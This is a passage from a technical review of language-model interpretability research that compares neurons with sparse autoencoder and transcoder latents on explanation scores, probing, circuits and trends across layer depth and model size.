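In this test, neurons were interpretable about as often as SAE latents, and transcoder latents more often than either. Most of the transcoder's lead over neurons comes from surface patterns, which may reveal less about what the model has learned. Dunefsky and colleagues found 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable in a similar test on Pythia 410M, so the rater here was unusually strict or had harder material.

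The blinding was only partly effective. In a separate task, the rater correctly identified 86% of the unchanged neurons, because their activations tended to be small and variable. The rater couldn't reliably identify the other three kinds.

The same paper counts low absorption as an advantage of neurons, because concepts were rarely split among several units. But the model with random weights had almost no absorption either, so low absorption isn't evidence of good units.

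### Broad concepts and two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with latents on sparse probing, using 113 classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and code. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a simple classifier on it. Neurons outperformed dictionary latents on average in all nine model-dictionary pairings. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUROC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for latents. Neurons did better on 70 tasks and latents on 18, with 25 ties.

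This is weaker evidence for sparse neurons than it seems. The paper's main text describes the neurons as sparsified, but its methods description suggests that the researchers split the activations by sign and used all of them. In the SAEBench results for Gemma 2 2B, keeping only ten neurons lowered the probing score from 0.827 to 0.768. Neurons may do well at probing because of the weak activations that thresholding removes. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that a unit can also do well on a probing task just because it responds to something correlated with the concept.

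They noticed that the tasks where latents did better consistently involved recognising pairs of words, so they built a larger test with 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Each positive example ended with the full phrase. The negative examples contained only one of the two words, in the same position, so a unit that responds to every "security" would make many mistakes. These negatives are harder than those in most explanation tests.

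In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best latent had an average AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for the best neuron. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a unit is about the phrase, so the researchers also checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder latent and 0.0% when it was a neuron.

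The gap depends heavily on the dictionary. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7% and neurons reached 0.6%. A plain TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, even though its AUROC was similar.

The number of units probably matters too. A layer with 10,240 neurons can't give each of many thousands of phrases its own neuron, whereas a dictionary with 262,000 latents has much more room. Results from Gemma 4 26B-A4B support this explanation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, and its blocks together contain about 90,000 neurons per layer. Its neurons passed the check for 20.1% of phrases, close to the Matryoshka transcoder's result on Qwen. The model also differs from Gemma 3 4B in other ways, so its larger number of neurons may not be the whole reason.

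### Latents that copy neurons

Many latents are near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron, after the split by sign. They count a match as close if the cosine similarity is above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. The table shows how common neuron features are in transcoders for four sizes of Gemma 3, using the 0.6 threshold. Each transcoder has 262,000 latents and is at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

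| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents in these dictionaries, but they account for most of the activity because they fire more than ten times as often as the others. The larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same width, which helps explain the rise in the middle column.

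With the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of activations in these four transcoders is lower, between 43% and 55% when averaged over the second half of each model's layers. Across all 13 public transcoders in the study, it ranges from 14% to 59%. The share is usually lower still in the first half of the layers.

A neuron feature fires about a third as often as the neuron it copies, and the neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly when the feature will fire. So for these features, the dictionary has learned a stricter threshold rather than a new direction. A researcher could get much the same unit by splitting the neuron by sign and ignoring its weaker activations.

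This complicates the usual comparison between random latents and random neurons. At that layer of Gemma 3 4B, 91% of the dictionary's latents aren't neuron features, so the average explanation score mostly reflects those latents. But someone reading the latents active on a text would mostly see copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't score the two groups separately, so we don't know which group is easier to explain.

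Human ratings in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that transcoders tend to copy the more interpretable neurons. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 23 of 50 neurons with a closely matching latent had a recognisable pattern, compared with 9 of 50 without one. Among the latents without a matching neuron, 20 were interpretable, so the transcoder also found clear patterns that no single neuron captured.

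It is harder to tell whether the model uses those other latents' directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a transcoder reproduces the effect of a small change in an MLP block's input on its output. In late layers, neuron features alone reproduced this effect as well as the whole transcoder did, and the remaining latents contributed little.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In TopK transcoders with 256,000 latents, about 20,000 latents reappeared in the second run, and around 60% of those were neuron features. The researchers argue that neuron features may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn from the neurons. But in their JumpReLU transcoders of the same width, about 67,000 latents reappeared and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features, so most of the latents that this design learns reliably don't copy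 any neuron.

### Small circuits of neurons

Explanations of individual units are more useful if a few units can account for what the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 neurons are enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B handles subject–verb agreement. Many researchers had assumed that each behaviour was spread over too many neurons for a few to account for it.

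The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The parents", where the next verb should be "are" rather than "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on that choice, kept the top ones, and set every other neuron to its average value. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, the faithfulness of the circuit $C$ that remains is

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

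where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. With about 200 neurons the circuits were nearly perfect, and they were as small as circuits made of SAE latents.

Earlier studies found neurons much worse than dictionary latents partly because they used an MLP block's outputs, each a weighted sum over all the neurons, as their baseline instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits made of those outputs had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neuron activations. A better method of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap.

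The comparison also favored SAEs by letting the part of the activations that an SAE failed to reconstruct enter the circuit as a unit if it seemed important enough. A circuit that includes this remainder can look small and accurate while depending on something that no latent explains. A circuit of neurons has no such remainder within the MLP blocks.

Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, so the researchers also studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions, published earlier by Choi and colleagues. The 23 fell into groups such as Texas, capitals and Austin. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. In most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of just one neuron, described as responding to "is" when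 referring to state capitals, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

Changing the group for the concept of a state didn't alter the model's top answer, though, so a group with a sensible description didn't always have an important role. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, the example doesn't show how interpretable the other 234 were. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

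### Sparsity and width during training

The studies so far made neurons sparse after training. *Sparse Transformer* did so during training, and varied the total number of neurons separately from the number active at once. It trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and scored 100 neurons from each model on a balanced detection test.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
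|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Medium dense | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Wide dense | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Wide sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Using 32 times as many neurons raised accuracy by 0.10. Limiting the wide model to eight active neurons raised it by another 0.20. Sparsity therefore mattered more than width in this experiment, and the average neuron in the sparse model scored very well without a dictionary. The researchers inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

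Some of the 0.20 may come from an easier test, since the average neuron in the wide sparse model is active on only 0.1% of tokens. The study doesn't compare neurons that fire equally often.

The result seems to conflict with the work of Bricken and colleagues, whose sparse neurons were still polysemantic. The number of neurons may explain the difference. In their example, the text has four possible patterns and the model has only one neuron. With four neurons, the model could use a separate one for each pattern and predict perfectly, so training would not push it to combine them. Sparsity may produce interpretable neurons only when the model has enough of them, and simple stories require fewer than ordinary text.

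Sparsity also has a price. The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to predict text as well as the dense model with 1,024.

The researchers used the sparse model to study how neurons with several meanings can arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one combined a sparse neuron for body parts after "own" with others for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time after "upon". The superposition hypothesis predicts such combinations, but a layer with an eighth as many neurons could hardly have imitated the sparse one without them.

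The sparse model also allows a rare test of dictionaries on language, because its real units are known. The researchers gave an SAE and a transcoder exactly the right width and number of active latents for one layer. The similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. A dictionary can therefore recover a model's neurons imprecisely even when they are already clear and sparse.

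### Combining neurons

A dictionary's remaining advantage is that it can build units from several neurons at once, which helps when each neuron has more than one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B while the model translated the Russian word for "red". One of the three neurons involved fired on "red" but also on "transparent" and "visibility", another on colour words in general, and the third on "red", "ted" and "teddy". One of their TopK transcoders had latents that fired most strongly only on "red", with directions that were mostly a mixture of a few such neurons. A dictionary doesn't always make this improvement. On the same prompt, the public *Gemma Scope* transcoder used only copies of the three neurons, including the one that also fires on "transparent".

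To see how common such mixed neurons are, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from the same layer and grouped each one's strong activations by which other neurons were also active. Given a new passage and two groups, Claude Sonnet picked the right group 93% of the time. Groups based on a transcoder's latents gave no real improvement, at 94% or less. This suggests that the rest of the layer contains the information needed to separate a neuron's meanings, and that simple clustering can find it. The test doesn't show how unrelated the meanings are, since two groups about different kinds of town would also be easy to tell apart.

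Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for useful combinations of neurons directly. They collected the activations of an MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ represents a group of neurons, with a weight for each member and zero for most of the layer. The entries of $Y$ are nonnegative and measure how strongly each group is present on each token. Like a dictionary, this method, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, rebuilds activations by adding up learned parts, but it has no encoder, and every part is explicitly a group of neurons.

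GPT-4o mini described each group from the text where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This is a lenient standard, because even a slightly better match counts. On this test the groups did about as well as public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and better than SAEs with the same number of latents and the same training text. They also steered the models better than the SAEs.

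The groups reveal structure that looking at one neuron at a time would miss. In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons. Amplifying that core made the model more likely to write any of the seven names, while amplifying the neurons unique to Sunday's group made "Sunday" more likely and the other six less likely. A neuron in the shared core would look vague by itself, but it has a clear role in combination with others.

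Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 groups per layer, while public dictionaries have tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale. A few hundred groups can cover broad concepts, such as days of the week, but not the thousands of two-word phrases on which dictionary latents most clearly outperformed neurons.

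## How scores change with layer depth and model size

In OpenAI's 2023 study, neurons were harder to explain in later layers and in larger models. For dictionary latents, however, only the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B score lower than the rest, and scores in the Pythia family rise with model size. But scores also rise with size in Pythia models with random weights, so the rise doesn't show that larger models have learned clearer units.

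### From early layers to late ones

GPT-2 XL's neurons score low overall, and Atkinson and Feucht report that their scores fall with depth. They also describe a decline in BERT, an older language model, for units from a sparse dictionary built in 2021. A language model summarised the short phrases that activated each unit most strongly, then wrote new text to fit the summary. The score was how much more the unit responded to this text than to unrelated text, in standard deviations of its activation. So the decline isn't limited to neurons or to simulation scores.

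Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They found that many early neurons respond to large collections of unrelated n-grams (short runs of tokens). Weight statistics and toy-model results together suggested that the first quarter of MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Neurons that seem to have one meaning, such as a neuron for Python code, were mostly in the middle layers.

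Both results can be true because OpenAI averaged scores over all neurons, while Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that matched particular concepts. A middle layer can contain a few very interpretable neurons and still have a low average score.

In Pythia-70M, latents outscored other directions by a smaller margin in deeper layers. By layer 4, the fifth of six, they scored about the same as the directions found by ICA. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later latents are harder to explain automatically. Later latents may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, and many are best described by their effect on the output, which the explainer didn't see.

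One latent in the last layer, for example, is active on text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of the closing parenthesis. The text before a closing parenthesis may be a date, an acronym or an ordinary phrase, so an explainer given only such text could easily miss what the examples have in common, although the latent's effect is obvious.

Heap and colleagues found that, within the Pythia family, fuzzing and detection scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters but showed no overall decline in the model with 1 billion.

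In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, scores were lowest in the earliest layers and stayed about constant after the first few. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 latents per layer, from the dictionaries with 131,000 latents. With samples of this size, the medians of two layers would need to differ by about 0.03 to be distinguishable from chance, so there could still be a small trend.

Some latents in early layers score well even though the average there is low. The paper prints explanations for latents that were active on one ordinary sentence. Of the three from layer 0, one, explained as "adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency", scored 0.88 and 0.83 on the two tests. Another, explained as various nouns for sports, social groups and objects, scored 0.70 and 0.57. A layer-5 latent for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88, while a layer-40 latent for verbs of necessity,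 ability and opportunity scored 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers didn't choose these latents by their scores, but there are too few to show a trend.

### What the public dictionary suites add

Several groups have released dictionaries for every layer of a model. These would be useful for studying how scores change with depth, but the groups' interpretability tests mostly addressed other questions.

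*Gemma Scope* summarises human ratings and simulation scores for latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The three designs scored about the same.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23, half from TopK SAEs and half from standard ones. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, then rated how consistent the pattern was, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). About 10% of the latents were uninterpretable, which the researchers confirmed by inspecting some by hand. This figure combines all three layers, so the rate could differ between them.

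The test also used only the strongest activations. He and colleagues note that their ratings may therefore miss a benefit of TopK, which removes many weak activations.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) scored latents from four layers of Gemma 3 1B, between about 25% and 85% of the way through the model. They report that latents that fire more often tend to be slightly less interpretable, so one layer may score lower than another only because its latents fire more often.

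*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied what happens to latents when an adjective is added to a noun, using the same four relative depths in several models. Some latents that are active on the noun alone switch off when the adjective is added. These "lost" latents tended to have the lowest average scores, though the difference from latents that stayed active was often within the margin of error. The study compared groups of latents within a layer, so this result doesn't show whether scores rise or fall with depth.

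### Effects on the output

Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores, which are based on a latent's effect on the model's output, were small in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B and clearly higher in the later ones. They think this is likely because later latents are closer to the output.

Random directions had uninterpretable effects even in late layers at the same intervention strength, so being close to the output isn't enough to produce a high score.

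The method may exaggerate the trend, however. Llama 3.1 8B wrote these explanations from ten passages and a list of the next tokens whose probabilities rose most when the researchers amplified the latent. Such a list suits a late latent that promotes particular words. An early latent may act mainly by changing what later layers compute, or by affecting words much further on. Its role could be just as simple, but the list might not show it.

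### From small models to large ones

Atkinson and Feucht write that OpenAI's explanation scores "plummet" as the model being explained grows. OpenAI suggests that the method may work poorly for larger models because their later layers are harder to explain. If so, the drop in scores with model size would partly be an effect of depth.

Neurons in larger models aren't always harder to explain. In the five-layer models trained on children's stories, neurons were easier to explain when the layers were wider. Those models had the same depth and learned from unusually simple text, so each neuron in a wider layer had to represent fewer concepts. A large general-purpose model also has more neurons, but it learns far more concepts.

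For latents, Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores rose with size across the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores rose in the trained models and in all the random versions, but not in the noise control. The random versions caught up with the trained ones as the models grew, so their scores must have risen faster. If better learning had caused the rise, it should have been larger in the trained models.

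The researchers suspect that the dictionaries' width is responsible, because it grew with the residual stream while the number of active latents stayed at 32.

| Model | Dimensions in the residual stream | Latents | Average firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 32,768 | 0.098% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 262,144 | 0.012% |

Latents in the largest model therefore fired one-eighth as often on average. They could be more specific, and the test is also easier for latents that fire rarely.

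But the same paper has evidence against this explanation. On Pythia 160M, the researchers varied the width eightfold, as large as the difference in the table, and describe the scores as stable. On Pythia 1B, latents in their very small dictionary fired four times as often as those in the standard one, yet the two dictionaries had similar scores. Width may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

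Scores may improve with model size partly because larger models have wider residual streams. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096, so the vectors for different tokens can overlap less in a larger model, even one with random weights. This would make it easier for a dictionary to find latents for single tokens, which are easy to explain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with scores improving in both trained and random models.

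Results for newer models don't show a consistent trend either. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared SAEs with skip transcoders. With the same number of latents active, SAE latents scored about 6 points higher on fuzzing for Gemma 2 2B than for Pythia 160M, but skip transcoder latents scored about 2 points lower for Gemma. The Gemma dictionaries were also four times as wide, and the two models differ in much more than size.

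It is unclear what a fair comparison between model sizes should hold constant. *AdaptiveK* (2025) used 16,384 latents for each of eight models, from Pythia 70M to two models with 14 billion parameters. This keeps dictionary size constant, but the ratio of latents to residual stream dimensions falls from 32 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. A large model may also have many more concepts for the same number of latents to cover.

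*Gemma Scope 2* provides better material for such a test. Its dictionaries cover five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in several widths and with the same L0 targets for each model. Researchers could compare models at equal width, at equal firing frequency, or at an equal ratio of latents to dimensions. McDougall and colleagues discuss interpretability results only for the 1-billion-parameter model.

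### Image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used people instead of language models to test how scale affects interpretability. They compared nine image models that differed in size, design, training objective and training data. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. Participants saw images showing what a unit responds to, then judged which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

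Model size and the other differences between the models had little or no effect on people's accuracy. With natural images as the explanation, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder, so the 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

This is fairly strong evidence that larger image models don't automatically have clearer units. It also shows that scores don't always fall sharply as models get larger, the way they did for neurons in OpenAI's study. However, the participants worked from images and never had to put the pattern into words. Some units could be easy to recognise but hard to describe, and those would fail a test based on written explanations.

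### Which explanations fit the results

The table shows the main trends. The Pythia row for simulation comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the other Pythia rows come from Heap and colleagues.

| Units | Model | Score | Compared across | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | GPT-2 XL | Simulation | Layers | Falls with depth |
| Dictionary units | BERT | Response to text written from the explanation | Layers | Falls with depth |
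| SAE latents | Pythia 70M | Simulation, lead over other directions | Layers | Lead shrinks with depth |
| SAE latents | Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M | Fuzzing and detection | Layers | Falls with depth |
| SAE latents | Pythia 1B | Fuzzing and detection | Layers | No overall fall |
| SAE latents | Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing and detection | Layers | Low in the first few layers, then flat |
| SAE latents | Gemma 2 9B | Intervention | Layers | Rises with depth |
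| Neurons | OpenAI's range of model sizes | Simulation | Model size | Falls |
| SAE latents | Pythia 70M to 6.9B, trained and random | Fuzzing | Model size | Rises for both |
| Units of image models | Nine image models | Human accuracy | Model size | Little or no change |

Greater abstraction, a common explanation for lower scores in later layers, doesn't account for all the results. Latents in trained models do respond to more varied tokens with depth, as measured by token entropy. But the decline in the smaller Pythia models also appeared in versions with random weights, whose latents don't become more complex in later layers, so abstraction can't explain the decline there. In Gemma 2 9B, later latents are probably more abstract than those in the first few layers, yet they score higher. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for Python code also suggests that an abstract unit can be easy to name.

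Some late units are also easier to describe by their effect on the output, as the closing-parenthesis latent shows, and this could lower scores that depend only on activating text. It doesn't seem to lower them much in Gemma 2 9B, where late layers score higher on interventions but no lower on fuzzing. A latent can have an understandable effect and also respond to a recognisable kind of text.

The explainer's limits fit the neuron results better. OpenAI kept GPT-4 as the explainer while the models it explained grew, and people's explanations of neurons scored higher than GPT-4's. Cunningham and colleagues add that language models sometimes struggled with patterns that depend on the previous or next token rather than the current one. If such patterns are more common in later layers or larger models, a fixed explainer will miss more of them. With Choi and colleagues' improved method, neurons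 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B later scored higher than GPT-2 XL's had, so larger models don't necessarily score lower.

Scores can rise with model size even when the explainer stays the same. Heap and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer throughout. However, many of their latents respond to a single token, and even a weak explainer can describe those.

Training dictionaries on too little data can also make scores fall with depth. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia 1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply in later ones. Cunningham and colleagues used far less training data than later studies did, which may partly explain why their latents lost their lead in the later layers. Too little training is less likely to explain the decline in Heap and colleagues' smaller models, because the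 results for Pythia 70M and 410M were qualitatively the same with ten times as much training data.

Differences in L0 explain little of the pattern in Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries for its first three layers have L0 values of 30, 33 and 36, among the lowest in the model. Their latents fire less often than most, which should make the test easier, but scores are lowest in these layers. L0 jumps from 30 to 56 between layers 13 and 14, but Paulo and colleagues describe the scores at these depths as constant. McDougall and colleagues likewise found that higher L0 values had no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B.

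Average scores for different layers may also cover different mixes of latents. In transcoders, for example, latents that copy neurons usually account for more of the activity in later layers.
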